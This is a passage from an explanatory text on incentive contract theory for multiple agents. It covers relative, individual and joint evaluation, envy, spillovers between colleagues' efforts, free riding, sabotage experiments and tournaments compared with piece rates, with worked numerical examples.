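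Relative evaluation can have this problem too. Glover gives an example in which each agent's effort affects the joint pattern of results in a more complicated way. Working raises an agent's chance of succeeding alone from 0 to 0.10 if the colleague works, but only from 0.10 to 0.15 if the colleague shirks. If effort costs 1, a bonus of 10 for succeeding alone makes both working an equilibrium, at an expected payment of only 1 per agent. But if both shirk, each expects 0.10 × 10 = 1, while switching to work would yield 0.15 × 10 − 1 = 0.5. Both shirking is therefore also an equilibrium, and the agents prefer it because each nets 0 when both work. To make working optimal whatever the colleague does, the principal would have to double the bonus to 20, which would also double her expected payment.

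Glover describes a cheaper remedy, developed with Anil Arya. The principal asks each agent to forecast his own result and pays a tiny reward for a correct forecast. She sets the rewards so that an agent does best to forecast success if he has worked and failure if he has shirked. When an agent forecasts failure, the principal raises his colleague's bonus from 10 to 20. The forecaster's own bonus depends on his colleague's forecast, so he loses nothing by being honest. An agent who expects his colleague to shirk now expects the larger bonus, which makes working worthwhile. Both agents therefore work and forecast success, and the principal almost never has to pay the larger bonus (in the model, she never does).

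Preventing a bad equilibrium can justify basing pay on a signal that the informativeness principle would exclude. Suppose the principal can audit each agent's effort, and one agent's audit reveals nothing about the other's effort. If she needs only partial implementation, she should ignore the colleague's audit when she pays an agent. Glover shows that if the agents prefer an equilibrium in which both shirk, and the principal wants to make working the better choice in every case, she should pay an agent more when his colleague's audit looks bad. This strengthens the agent's incentive when the colleague may be shirking and costs the principal less when both work.

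Individual evaluation keeps the agents' choices separate only if the principal does not intervene in their projects. In another of Glover's examples, she steps in whenever both projects are about to fail and turns both into successes. Without her help, an agent succeeds with probability 0.8 if he works and 0.6 if he shirks. The rescue raises the smallest individual bonus that can induce both agents to work from 5 to 6.25. At that bonus, both working and both shirking are equilibria, but the agents earn 4.25 each if both work and 4.75 each if both shirk. When one agent shirks, his project is more likely to fail, so his colleague is more likely to be rescued if the colleague's project is failing too. Paying an agent only when he succeeds and his colleague fails solves this problem, because a rescue makes both projects succeed.

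### The scheme the agents would choose

If both agents work, each earns his rent. With work costing 1, the rents are

- relative evaluation: (p0(1 − p1) − γ) / ((1 − p1)(p1 − p0)) = (0.12 − γ)/0.12;
- individual evaluation: p0/(p1 − p0) = 1;
- joint evaluation: (p0p1 + γ) / (p1(p1 − p0)) = (0.18 + γ)/0.18.

At γ = 0.08 these come to 0.33, 1 and 1.44, so the agents rank the schemes in the opposite order to the principal. The rankings are also opposite at γ = −0.08, where joint evaluation costs the principal least and gives the agents 0.56, while relative evaluation would give them 1.67.

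The agents would therefore prefer individual evaluation where relative evaluation works best, and they would gain from agreeing to shirk if they could enforce the agreement. But sometimes both they and the principal are better off under relative evaluation. If a success is worth only 5 more to her than a failure, she pays for work under relative evaluation but not under individual evaluation, so the agents earn 0.33 each instead of nothing. The agents lose from relative evaluation only if the principal would otherwise have paid them to work under a more generous scheme.

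### When agents compare their pay

These calculations assume that agents care only about their own pay and effort. Itoh (2003), in *Moral Hazard and Other-Regarding Preferences*, lets them compare their pay as well. An agent's utility is then

pay − cost of effort − α × (amount he is behind) − λα × (amount he is ahead).

The number α measures how much an agent dislikes earning less than his colleague. If λ is positive, he also dislikes earning more and is inequity averse. If λ is negative, he enjoys earning more and is status-seeking. Itoh assumes λ lies between −1 and 1, so being behind always matters at least as much as being ahead. The projects are independent, so without these feelings all three schemes would cost the principal 2 per agent.

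Take α = 0.2 and λ = 0.5, and suppose that the principal pays W for succeeding alone. If the colleague fails, success brings the agent W, less 0.1W for the discomfort of being ahead. If the colleague succeeds, success brings the agent no money but spares him the 0.2W that he would have suffered from being behind. Working raises his chance of success by 0.3, so the incentive constraint is

0.3 × (0.4 × 0.9W + 0.6 × 0.2W) ≥ 1, or W ≥ 6.94.

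The principal pays this bonus with probability 0.24, so her expected payment falls from 2 to 1.67.

Dislike of falling behind motivates an agent because working makes it less likely. Its effect resembles that of the fine that limited liability rules out: an agent who fails while his colleague succeeds suffers as if he had lost 0.2 × 6.94 = 1.39. Discomfort at being ahead works in the other direction, since it takes some of the pleasure out of winning. Relative evaluation is the cheaper scheme if envy has the larger effect on effort, which Itoh shows is the case when

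λ < p1/(1 − p1).

In the running example the right-hand side is 1.5, so the condition always holds. It can fail for projects that succeed less than half the time, because a successful agent is then usually ahead of a colleague who failed. If p1 were 0.4, the right-hand side would be 0.67, and joint evaluation would be cheaper for agents with λ = 0.8. Itoh finds that in such cases joint evaluation can remain the best scheme even with a small common shock, which would favour relative evaluation if agents cared only about themselves.

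| What agents care about | Relative | Individual | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only their own pay (α = 0) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Also dislike being ahead (α = 0.2, λ = 0.5) | 1.67 | 1.85 | 2.00 |
| Enjoy being ahead (α = 0.2, λ = −0.5) | 1.43 | 1.72 | 2.00 |

Joint evaluation costs the same in every row because the agents always receive equal pay and so have nothing to envy. Individual evaluation also becomes cheaper because one agent sometimes earns a bonus when the other doesn't, but the pay gap is smaller than under relative evaluation.

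The principal can exploit envy only as long as the agents accept the job. At α = 0.2 and λ = 0.5, an agent expects 1.67 in pay, spends 1 on effort and loses 0.50 to unpleasant comparisons, so he is 0.17 better off than if he had refused. At α = 0.25 this gain falls to zero. If he minds inequality more than that, he turns down a contract that pays only for succeeding alone, so the principal has to pay for joint success too. At α = 0.5 the best contract pays 3.33 for succeeding alone and 2.22 for joint success. Expected pay stays at 1.60 however much further α rises, because the principal has to compensate the agents for the added discomfort.

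The results also depend on what agents compare. Colleagues who know how hard the other works may compare pay minus effort. Under joint evaluation, a shirker then receives the same pay as his working colleague without the effort, so he is always ahead by 1 and feels guilty. At α = 0.2 and λ = 0.5, this guilt reduces the cost of joint evaluation from 2 to 1.80, while the cost of relative evaluation rises slightly to 1.71. If αλ reaches p0/p1, which is 0.5 here, guilt removes the rent and joint evaluation costs only 1. The bad equilibrium remains, however, because two agents who both shirk have no reason to feel guilty towards each other. Itoh regards it as an empirical question whether people include effort in the comparison.

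Envy helps Itoh's principal because limited liability leaves the agents with a rent that she can reduce. *Relative Pay for Non-Relative Performance* (DeMarzo and Kaniel, 2016) reaches a very different conclusion for risk-averse agents with no floor on their pay. These agents earn no rent, so the principal must compensate them for any extra risk, including the risk of earning less than their peers. She reduces that risk by paying an agent more when his peers do well, because their pay is high then.

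The effect is easy to calculate for two agents. Let ρ be the correlation coefficient between their outputs, and suppose that an agent cares about his own pay minus a share δ of his colleague's. For every unit by which the agent's pay rises with his own output, it should change with the colleague's output by

(δ − ρ)/(1 − δρ).

In the running example, γ = 0.08 corresponds to a correlation coefficient of one third when both agents work. With that coefficient and no concern for the colleague's pay, this expression is −0.33, which is ordinary relative evaluation. With δ = 0.5 it is +0.20, so a colleague's good result raises the agent's pay. DeMarzo and Kaniel show that a single principal who commits to public contracts gets the same output for the same average pay as she would from agents who made no comparisons. Concern for colleagues' pay is another possible reason why executives' pay rises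 with the market, and it doesn't require their effort to matter more in good times.

### When agents misjudge their chances

An agent decides whether to work based on the probabilities he believes, but the principal's expected payment depends on the true ones. Overconfidence can therefore make him cheaper or more expensive to motivate. Under individual evaluation, an agent who thinks that working gives him a 0.7 chance of success, instead of the true 0.6, will work for a bonus of 1/0.4 = 2.50, and his true expected pay is 1.50. If he instead overestimates only his chance of success when shirking, believing it is 0.4 when it is 0.3, he needs a bonus of 5, and his true expected pay is 3.

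Santos-Pinto (2008), in *Positive Self-Image and Incentives in Organizations*, finds that an agent's mistakes about his own ability always benefit the principal if she can see his effort, but may help or hurt her if she cannot. Santos-Pinto (2026), in a note of corrections under the same title, limits the favourable result under hidden effort to cases where the agent's high opinion of himself makes him both more willing to accept the contract and less tempted to choose a lower effort.

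When agents misjudge their colleagues, the principal can save money by linking their pay, even if the projects are independent. If an agent thinks that his working colleague succeeds only half the time, he overestimates his chance of being the only one to succeed. A relative bonus of 1/(0.3 × 0.5) = 6.67 is then enough to motivate him, and it costs the principal 0.24 × 6.67 = 1.60. If he puts the colleague's chance at 0.7, a joint bonus of 4.76 is enough and costs her 1.71. Both schemes cost less than individual evaluation, which costs 2. Fleckinger and colleagues note that the agent only has to be mistaken about relative ability and need not be overconfident.

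The principal has to know whether the agents overestimate or underestimate their colleagues' chances of success. If she offers 8.33 for succeeding alone to an agent who thinks that his colleague succeeds 80% of the time, he values the extra chance of winning at only 0.3 × 0.2 × 8.33 = 0.50, so he shirks, whether or not he is right about the colleague.

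## What if one agent's effort changes another's chance of success?

So far, an agent's effort has affected only his own chance of success, but it can also affect his colleague's. Fleckinger and colleagues give the example of two retailers who sell for the same manufacturer. If their products go together, as printers and ink do, one retailer's promotion also brings customers to the other, and economists call their efforts *complements*. If they sell the same product in the same town, each wins some customers at the other's expense, and their efforts are called *substitutes*.

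To see what this does to pay, suppose that the agents' luck is independent. If both work, each succeeds with probability 0.6. If one shirks, his own chance falls to 0.3 as before, but now his colleague's chance also changes, to q. The incentive efficiencies are

- success, whatever the colleague's result: 1 − 0.3/0.6 = 0.5;
- joint success: 1 − (0.3 × q)/(0.6 × 0.6);
- succeeding alone: 1 − (0.3 × (1 − q))/(0.6 × 0.4).

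If q is 0.6, all three have the same incentive efficiency. If q is lower, joint success has the highest, and if q is higher, succeeding alone does. The principal should therefore use joint evaluation when the agents' efforts are complements and relative evaluation when they are substitutes. If the agents don't affect each other, individual evaluation does as well as either.

| | Complements (q = 0.5) | No effect (q = 0.6) | Substitutes (q = 0.7) |
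|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of joint success if he shirks (0.36 if he works) | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Chance of succeeding alone if he shirks (0.24 if he works) | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Bonus for joint success | 4.76 | 5.56 | 6.67 |
| Bonus for succeeding alone | 11.11 | 8.33 | 6.67 |
| Expected pay, joint | 1.71 | 2.00 | 2.40 |
| Expected pay, individual | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Expected pay, relative | 2.67 | 2.00 | 1.60 |

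A colleague's result is useful here because the agent helped to cause it, whereas earlier it was useful as evidence about the economy or the weather. When the ink seller does well, for example, the printer seller has probably been promoting printers. Quintero reaches the same rule in a model where effort and output can take any value in a range. With substitutes, the best scheme in that model is a tournament that pays the winner only if he beats the runner-up by a wide margin.

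Effort that is cheap to induce may not be worth much. An agent who works raises the expected number of successes from 0.8 to 1.2 when efforts are complements, but only from 1.0 to 1.2 when they are substitutes, because some of his sales would otherwise have gone to his colleague. Relative evaluation costs just 1.60 with substitutes partly because the bonus also rewards him for his colleague's lost sales.

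Many colleagues affect each other and also share luck. Suppose that the agents in the complements column also face a common shock, which adds γ to the chance of matching results. The joint bonus stays at 4.76 and the relative bonus at 11.11, but the shock changes how likely the principal is to pay them. At γ = 0.06, all three schemes cost 2. At γ = 0.08, relative evaluation costs 1.78 and joint evaluation 2.10. The principal therefore needs to know the size of γ as well as its sign, which was all she needed without complements.

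### One project and one result

Sometimes agents' efforts are so closely connected that the principal can observe only one result, and so can pay only for joint success. Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz wrote in 1972 that a team's output is not simply the sum of its members' separate outputs. *Incentive Design with Spillovers* (2024) mentions startup executives who hold company stock and a marketing team that earns a bonus for reaching a sales target.

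Suppose a shared project succeeds with probability 0.8 if both agents work, 0.4 if only one does and 0.2 if neither does. If his colleague works, an agent raises the chance of success by 0.4 by working too, so a bonus of 1/0.4 = 2.5 is enough to motivate him. The principal expects to pay each agent 0.8 × 2.5 = 2, or 4 in total.

However, an agent whose colleague shirks raises the chance of success by only 0.2. That is worth 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5 to him, less than his effort costs, so both shirking is also an equilibrium. This is another stag hunt. It arises because effort has *increasing returns*: an agent's work adds more when his colleague works too. (Papers on shared projects often call this complementarity, although here any useful effort raises both agents' chance of a bonus.)

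If the principal doesn't trust the agents to coordinate, she could offer each of them 5. Working would then be worthwhile even alongside a shirker, but her expected payments would double to 8. Eyal Winter found a cheaper solution in *Incentives and Discrimination* (2003), which appeared in the *American Economic Review* in 2004. The principal publicly offers 5 to one agent and 2.5 to the other. The first agent works whatever he expects his colleague to do. The second knows this, so the smaller bonus is enough for him. Total expected pay is 0.8 × 7.5 = 6. (As before, the principal has to raise each bonus very slightly to break ties.)

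The agents are identical, yet one earns a rent of 3 and the other 1. The paper proves that if the principal requires a single equilibrium, every cheapest scheme pays each agent a different amount if and only if effort has increasing returns. Winter's (2024) lectures, also titled *Incentives and Discrimination*, describe a project with three tasks, all of which must succeed. An agent who works always completes his task, and one who shirks completes it half the time. If the agents' effort costs are 1, 1.00001 and 1.00002, the cheapest bonuses are about 8, 4 and 2, with the largest going to the agent whose effort costs least. Large differences in pay are therefore weak evidence that agents differ much in ability.

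If effort has decreasing returns, unequal pay has no such advantage. Suppose the two-agent project succeeds with probability 0.6, instead of 0.4, when only one agent works. Work then adds 0.2 if the colleague works and 0.4 if he shirks. A bonus of 5 is just enough to induce work if the colleague works and more than enough if he shirks, so the principal can offer 5 to both agents without creating a second equilibrium. Bose, Pal and Sappington (2008) find the same pattern in *Asymmetric Treatment of Identical Agents in Teams*, with unequal treatment best when contributions are complements and equal treatment best when they are substitutes or independent.

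### Secret bonuses and visible effort

Winter's result assumes that the agents know each other's bonuses. Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport (2020) show in *Rank Uncertainty in Organizations* that the principal can do better by keeping them secret. In the two-agent project with increasing returns, suppose that she privately offers the first agent either 5 or 2.5, with equal probability, and tells the second only these odds. The second agent knows that his colleague will work if offered 5. Even if he expects his colleague to shirk at 2.5, his own work raises the chance of success by 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3 on average, so a bonus of 3.33 is enough to make him work. Because the second agent works, the first also works when offered 2.5.

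This scheme costs 5.67 in total, on average. A more elaborate version keeps both agents unsure of their rank and pays each about 3.33, which lowers the total to 5.33. Equal pay is then cheapest, unless contracts must be public, in which case unequal pay is. The saving disappears if agents can show each other their contracts. Halac and colleagues suggest this could help explain why many firms forbid employees to discuss their pay.

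Letting one agent see the other's effort can save even more, as Winter (2006) found in *Optimal incentives for sequential production processes*. Suppose the second agent starts only after seeing whether the first has worked. With a bonus of 2.5, the second agent works if the first has worked and shirks otherwise. If the first agent shirks, the chance of success therefore falls from 0.8 to 0.2, instead of to 0.4. A bonus of 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67 is then enough to make the first agent work.

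| Arrangement | Bonuses | Total expected pay | Is both shirking an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal bonuses, simultaneous work | 2.50 and 2.50 | 4.00 | Yes |
| Larger equal bonuses, simultaneous work | 5.00 and 5.00 | 8.00 | No |
| Unequal public bonuses, simultaneous work | 5.00 and 2.50 | 6.00 | No |
| Secret bonuses, simultaneous work | About 3.33 each | 5.33 | No |
| Second agent sees the first one's effort | 1.67 and 2.50 | 3.33 | No |

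The sequential scheme costs less than the others because the second agent's reaction replaces part of the first agent's bonus. This works only if the second agent would shirk after seeing the first agent shirk. In the example with decreasing returns, he would instead have more reason to work, so letting him watch his colleague would save the principal nothing. Li and Xiong, in *Incentives in Networked Teams*, find a similar difference in teams whose members prepare, observe some of their colleagues' preparation and then decide whether to continue. Who observes whom affects incentives when efforts are complements but not when they are substitutes.

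### Free riding

The principal in these examples can promise bonuses without regard to what the project earns, but partners with no outside owner can only divide the proceeds. Alchian and Demsetz argued that this division leads to *free riding* when nobody can tell the partners' contributions apart. Each partner bears the full burden of his effort but receives only a share of what it produces.

Suppose two partners run the project with increasing returns and a success is worth 4. If one partner works, the other's effort adds 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 to expected proceeds and costs him 1. But he receives only half of the 1.6, or 0.8, so he shirks. Each partner would have to receive the whole 4 to take full account of what his effort adds, but they can't both receive it.

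Alchian and Demsetz concluded that a team needs an owner who monitors its members. But monitoring is costly, and the outside shareholders who own many companies know little about who contributes what. Holmstrom suggested in 1982 that an owner can help without monitoring, by allowing the team's pay to differ from the project's earnings.

The partners can apply this idea by each leaving a deposit of 0.5 with an outsider. If the project succeeds, they divide the proceeds and the deposits, which gives them 2.5 each. If it fails, the outsider keeps the deposits. Working is now worthwhile for a partner who expects the other to work. If both work, each nets 0.8 × 2.5 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, compared with 0.4 if they split the proceeds without deposits and both shirk, and the outsider expects to make 0.2. Without the outsider, the partners would get their deposits back after a failure, so failure would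 carry no penalty. They also need enough money for the deposits and enough trust to avoid the equilibrium in which both shirk.

Free riding is less serious when each member is indispensable. If the project could succeed only with both partners working, a partner who shirked would lose his whole expected share of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. He would then work without any deposit, as long as he expected the other partner to work too.

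With two separate projects and complementary efforts, the cheapest contract pays the agents only when both succeed. The principal therefore loses nothing by seeing only the total number of successes, as under negative correlation, provided she trusts the agents to coordinate. If efforts are substitutes and she sees only the total, her best option is to pay for joint success, which costs her 2.40 per agent instead of 1.60.

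### Help and sabotage

An agent may also affect his colleague's result through actions separate from his own work. A salesperson can help a colleague by passing on a promising lead, or hurt him by not passing on a customer's message. Itoh studied such help in 1991, and Edward Lazear studied sabotage in 1989.

Suppose that both agents work on separate projects and neither one's ordinary effort affects the other. An agent can also help, which raises his colleague's chance of success from 0.6 to 0.7, or sabotage, which lowers it to 0.5. At the bonuses calculated in the earlier sections, his expected pay changes as follows:

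| Scheme | Bonus | If he helps | If he sabotages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 3.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint | 5.56 | +0.33 | −0.33 |
| Relative | 8.33 | −0.50 | +0.50 |

Under joint evaluation, an agent helps his colleague if doing so costs him less than 0.33. Under relative evaluation, he would refuse to help even if it cost him nothing, and he would accept a cost of up to 0.50 to sabotage his colleague. Under individual evaluation, he has no financial reason to help or sabotage.

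Sabotage can leave everyone worse off. At γ = 0.08, the principal's expected payment under relative evaluation is 1.33 per agent if nobody sabotages. If sabotage costs an agent 0.2, both agents will do it, and each agent's chance of success falls to 0.5. The expected number of successes falls from 1.2 to 1, while the principal's expected payment per agent rises to 1.42 because mixed results become more common. Each agent's net payoff falls from 0.33 to 0.22.

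The principal can prevent sabotage by narrowing the gap between the pay for succeeding alone and the pay for joint success. An agent who works gains 0.6 × 0.1 times that gap by lowering a colleague's chance by 0.1, so if sabotage costs the agent 0.2, a gap of 3.33 makes it unprofitable. The cheapest such contract that still induces work pays 5.33 for succeeding alone and 2 for joint success. It costs the principal 1.73 per agent, more than relative evaluation would cost if sabotage were impossible but less than the 2 under individual evaluation. If sabotage cost the agent less, the gap would have to be smaller, and if it cost nothing, only individual or joint evaluation would remove the motive.

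### A laboratory test of sabotage

Saboteurs usually hide what they do, so field evidence is scarce. In a study published in 1998, Robert Drago and Gerald Garvey surveyed workers about how willing their colleagues were to help. The answers suggested that workers helped each other less where promotion incentives were strong, although workers may not answer such questions accurately. Luis Garicano and Ignacio Palacios-Huerta studied football after a change that increased the reward for winning. Shots on goal and yellow cards both tended to rise, which they interpreted as signs of more effort and more sabotage, respectively.

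In *Sabotage in Tournaments*, Harbring and Irlenbusch (2009) ran a laboratory contest that let them record sabotage directly. They divided 336 students into groups of one principal and three agents, who kept the same roles for 30 rounds. In each round, the principal either offered no contract or chose a total wage bill of 300 or 600 and a gap of 0, 48, 96, 144 or 192 between one winner's prize and two equal losers' prizes. Each agent then chose an effort between 0 and 100 and, in most versions, a level of sabotage between 0 and 50. An agent's output was his effort plus a random number between −60 and 60, minus the sabotage chosen by the other two agents. The agent with the highest output won.

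One more unit of either effort or sabotage raises an agent's chance of winning by 1/120, so it is worth the prize gap divided by 120. Effort e costs e²/70 and sabotage s costs s²/20. An agent who cares only about money is therefore predicted to choose effort equal to 7/24 of the gap and sabotage equal to 1/12 of it. At the widest gap, effort is 56 and sabotage is 16. Both of his rivals also sabotage him, so his expected output is 56 − 2 × 16 = 24.

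| Increase for each extra unit of prize gap | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | 0.292 | 0.110 |
| Sabotage | 0.083 | 0.041 |
| Output | 0.125 | 0.030 |

Students responded in the predicted direction, but less strongly than predicted. Compared with equal pay, the widest pay gap raised effort by about 21 and sabotage by about 8. Because each unit of sabotage reduced the output of two colleagues, the extra sabotage cancelled roughly 16 of the 21 units of extra effort. In the basic version, average sabotage was 5.7 even under equal pay, when agents had to pay for it and could not gain from it, so their motives were not purely financial.

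Harbring and Irlenbusch also examined several ways of reducing sabotage:

- **Higher pay for everyone.** Agents exerted about 9 units more effort when the wage bill was 600, but they did not sabotage less. More effort both repaid the principal's generosity and improved an agent's chance of winning, whereas less sabotage would have hurt that chance.
- **Calling it sabotage.** The basic instructions asked agents to choose two numbers, A and B. When the instructions instead spoke of employees, work and sabotage, average sabotage fell from 9.5 to 7.1.
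- **Communication.** When the principal and agents could send messages to the whole group, average sabotage fell to 4.4 and effort rose from 34.3 to 43.6. Principals chose the high wage bill with equal pay in almost half of the rounds. In the last round, with no future cooperation at stake, the effects on effort and sabotage disappeared.

When sabotage was impossible, principals used unequal prizes about 85% of the time. The published version, Harbring and Irlenbusch (2011), confirms that they did so less often when agents could sabotage. In a related experiment by Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and David Huffman, an agent could destroy a rival's entire output. Agents did this less often when the prize gap was small, and principals responded by offering smaller gaps.

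Sabotage can also reduce effort indirectly. Jeffrey Carpenter, Peter Hans Matthews and John Schirm ran an experiment in which competitors could influence how each other's work was measured. Participants worked less because they expected their rivals to mark them down.

The principal can also separate the agents. Fleckinger and colleagues recommend this under relative evaluation because agents who work side by side may agree not to compete. Distance also makes many kinds of sabotage harder. Under joint evaluation, they recommend keeping agents together so that they can cooperate. Separation suits salespeople with their own territories, who have little help to offer each other. When agents' efforts are complements, separation may also prevent the help that makes them productive.

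## When does a contest for a fixed prize beat paying for output?

The principal pays the bonus for succeeding alone only when the two agents' results differ. But a tournament always has a winner, as when several vice-presidents compete to become president. The usual alternative to a tournament is a *piece rate*, which pays each agent in proportion to his own output.

The standard comparison comes from Lazear and Rosen's *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (1981). Workers in their model can produce any amount, rather than only succeed or fail. A worker's output is q = μ + ε, where μ is his effort and ε is luck, which averages zero. Effort costs him C(μ), and each extra unit costs more than the last. Two workers compete, and the one with the higher output receives W1 while the other receives W2, regardless of the size of the lead.

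### Effort depends on the prize gap

A worker who tries a little harder becomes a little more likely to win, and winning is worth W1 − W2 to him. He adds effort until the last unit costs as much as it adds to his expected prize. Identical workers choose the same effort in equilibrium, which satisfies

C'(μ) = (W1 − W2) × g(0).

Here C'(μ) is the cost of one more unit of effort, and g is the probability density of the difference between the two workers' luck. Extra effort changes the winner only in a near tie, and g(0) measures how common near ties are. When luck matters more, near ties are rarer, so the prize gap has to be larger to induce the same effort. Raising both prizes by the same amount makes the job more attractive but leaves effort unchanged.

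If a unit of output is worth V, effort is efficient when C'(μ) = V. A piece rate of V achieves this, because the worker keeps everything his effort adds. A tournament with a prize gap of V/g(0) achieves it too. Lazear and Rosen assume that firms compete for workers until they make no profit, so the two prizes must add up to the expected value of the two workers' output:

W1 = Vμ + V/(2g(0)) and W2 = Vμ − V/(2g(0)).

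Suppose that effort μ costs C(μ) = μ²/2, output is worth 1 per unit, and luck follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The marginal cost of effort is C'(μ) = μ, so the efficient effort is 1. The difference in luck between the two workers has a variance of 2, so its density at zero is g(0) = 1/(2√π) = 0.282. The prize gap is therefore 1/0.282 = 3.54, and the prizes are 1 + 1.77 = 2.77 and 1 − 1.77 = −0.77. Each worker expects to earn 1 and has an effort cost of 0.5, as he would under a piece rate, so risk-neutral workers have no reason to prefer either scheme.

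Lazear and Rosen describe these prizes as a wage plus a bet. Each worker receives 1, his expected output, and stakes 1.77 on winning, so his pay matches neither his expected nor his actual output. They use this to explain why a vice-president's salary may triple on the day he becomes president, even though his skills have not. The prospect of that salary has motivated him and his rivals for years.

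If both schemes produce the same effort, the choice between them can depend on the cost of measurement. Lazear and Rosen suggest that salespeople earn piece rates because a firm can easily count their sales, while executives compete for promotion because it is easier to judge who did better than to measure how much each contributed.

### When the loser cannot pay

The loser in this example has to pay the firm 0.77. If pay cannot be negative, a gap of 3.54 requires a winner's prize of 3.54, but the two workers together produce only 2 on average. With these costs, an effort of μ requires a prize of 3.54μ, while expected output is 2μ, so the firm loses money at any positive effort.

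A piece rate runs into the same limit, though less often. If luck is normally distributed, output is negative about 16% of the time, and the worker would have to pay for the loss. The equivalence therefore depends on workers being able to pay when they do badly. Individual evaluation was ideal in the two-outcome model under the same assumption.

The loser would not have to pay if luck mattered less. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the prizes are 1.89 and 0.11. But Nalebuff and Stiglitz (1983), in *Prizes and incentives*, point out that a tournament can also have too little luck. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the prizes are 1.35 and 0.65. A worker who does nothing is almost sure to lose, but he keeps the 0.65, whereas a worker who makes the efficient effort nets 0.50 on average. Each would rather do nothing if the other works, so both working is no longer an equilibrium.

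### How much risk each scheme creates

For risk-averse workers, the variance of pay gives a rough comparison of the schemes. Each scheme below induces an effort of 1 in the running example with normally distributed luck. The last column adds a common shock with a variance of 3, which raises or lowers both workers' output by the same amount.

| Scheme | Variance of pay, no common shock | Variance of pay, common shock |
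|---|---|---|
| Piece rate | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| Bonus for beating a fixed standard | 1.57 | 6.28 |
| Pay for the difference between the two outputs | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Tournament | 3.14 | 3.14 |
| Tournament that counts a lead of less than 1 as a tie | 2.48 | 2.48 |

Without a common shock, pay varies about three times as much under the tournament as under the piece rate, measured by variance. A common shock raises the variance of piece-rate pay but cancels out when the workers are compared with each other. In this example, tournament pay has the lower variance once the variance of the shock exceeds 2.14.

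A tournament also wastes information because it pays the same for a narrow win as for a wide one. Paying workers based on the difference between their outputs removes the same common shock and exposes them to less risk. If the firm prefers fixed prizes, it can require a minimum lead and pay both workers the average prize when neither achieves it. Nalebuff and Stiglitz prove that some minimum lead always improves on the simple tournament when luck is symmetric. The firm has to offer a larger prize but awards it less often.

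Lazear and Rosen also report numerical examples in which mildly risk-averse workers prefer a tournament even when there is no common shock, but these examples seem to contain a calculation error. In one, the worker has other income of 100, his utility is half the square root of his total income, and luck has a variance of only 0.1. His income net of effort averages 100.5, so a piece rate should give him a utility very close to 0.5 × √100.5 = 5.01248. The published table gives 5.01216, which is below the tournament's 5.01247. With the corrected figure, he prefers the piece rate, and the same correction reverses the preference in the other examples.

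A tournament can still beat a piece rate without a common shock if luck has an unusual distribution. Nalebuff and Stiglitz give an example in which luck is usually either very good or very bad. Workers with similar luck then often finish close together, so a small prize gap is enough to motivate them. But this comparison covers only pay that rises linearly with output, and a principal could offer other individual contracts.

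### Tournaments against the best individual contracts

Green and Stokey (1983), in *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts*, make the broader comparison. They allow any number of risk-averse agents, any list of prizes and any individual contract. Each agent's output depends on his effort and his own luck, plus a common shock that the principal cannot see. They reach three results:

- Without a common shock, the best individual contracts beat any tournament that induces effort.
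- If the common shock is spread widely enough, the best tournament beats the best individual contracts.
- As the number of agents grows, the best tournament comes to do as well as the contracts the principal would offer if she could see the shock.

To prove that the principal does better with individual contracts than with a tournament when there is no common shock, Green and Stokey replace each uncertain prize with a sure payment. Suppose an agent's utility is the square root of his pay, and the prizes are 9 and 1. An agent whose output is exactly average has an even chance of either prize, so his expected utility is (3 + 1)/2 = 2. A sure payment of 4 would give him the same utility, while the tournament pays him 5 on average.

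For each level of output, the principal can work out how likely an agent is to win each prize if everyone makes the intended effort, and promise him the sure amount that gives the same expected utility. Every level of effort then brings him the same expected utility as in the tournament, so he chooses the same effort. The principal pays less because she no longer compensates him for the risk from his colleagues' luck. Without a common shock, she can learn nothing about his effort from that luck.

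The second result holds because an agent's own output is almost useless as evidence of effort when the shared shock varies widely. Green and Stokey put an upper limit on the utility an agent can get from money, so the principal cannot make up for weak evidence with large bonuses. Once the shock varies enough, the best individual contract is a flat wage, and nobody works. The tournament is unaffected, because a shock that adds the same amount to everyone's output leaves the ranking unchanged. The principal doesn't need to know how large such shocks tend to be.

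With only two agents, however, a tournament removes the common shock from an agent's pay but adds his colleague's luck. In a large group, individual luck averages out, so an agent's rank becomes an accurate measure of his output net of the shock. The principal can take the contract she would offer if she could see the shock and divide that contract into steps, with one payment for the best 1% of results, another for the next 1%, and so on. She then offers these payments as prizes. In a group of many thousands, an agent whose result belongs in the top 1% will almost certainly rank there.

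In a small group, the principal can usually do better than a tournament by using how far apart the outputs are as well as their ranking, and Green and Stokey do not claim that a tournament is generally the best contract.

### Shocks that change the return to effort

Green and Stokey's shock adds the same amount to output whether or not an agent works. Nalebuff and Stiglitz study a shock θ that multiplies effort, so output is θμ + ε. The agents sign the contract, see θ and then choose their effort. The principal never sees θ.

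Suppose the costs, luck and prize gap of 3.54 stay the same, but good and bad times are equally likely, with θ equal to 1.8 in good times and 0.2 in bad times. An extra unit of effort adds θ units of output, so it raises the chance of winning by θ times as much as before. The agents choose an effort of 1.8 in good times and 0.2 in bad times. Both levels are efficient, and the principal does not have to change the prizes. Nalebuff and Stiglitz compare this flexibility with grading on a curve, which lets a teacher use the same scale for an easy exam and a hard one.

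Risk-neutral agents would choose the same efforts under a piece rate of 1, but their pay would average 3.24 in good times and 0.04 in bad times. These swings add 2.56 to the variance of pay, for a total of 3.56, compared with 3.14 under the tournament. Nalebuff and Stiglitz show that slightly risk-averse agents are better off under the scheme with the lower variance, which here is the tournament. If θ varied only between 1.5 and 0.5, the piece rate's variance would be 2, and it would be better for them.

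Piece rates also work less well when agents are more risk averse. Agents earn more in good times, so extra money is worth less to them just when their effort is most productive. They may barely increase their effort then, or even reduce it.

Celentani and Loveira found that such a shock could justify paying a manager more when his colleague succeeds, but managers in their model cannot adjust their effort to current conditions. Nalebuff and Stiglitz also compare tournaments with individual pay, not with joint evaluation.

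### A prize that someone always wins

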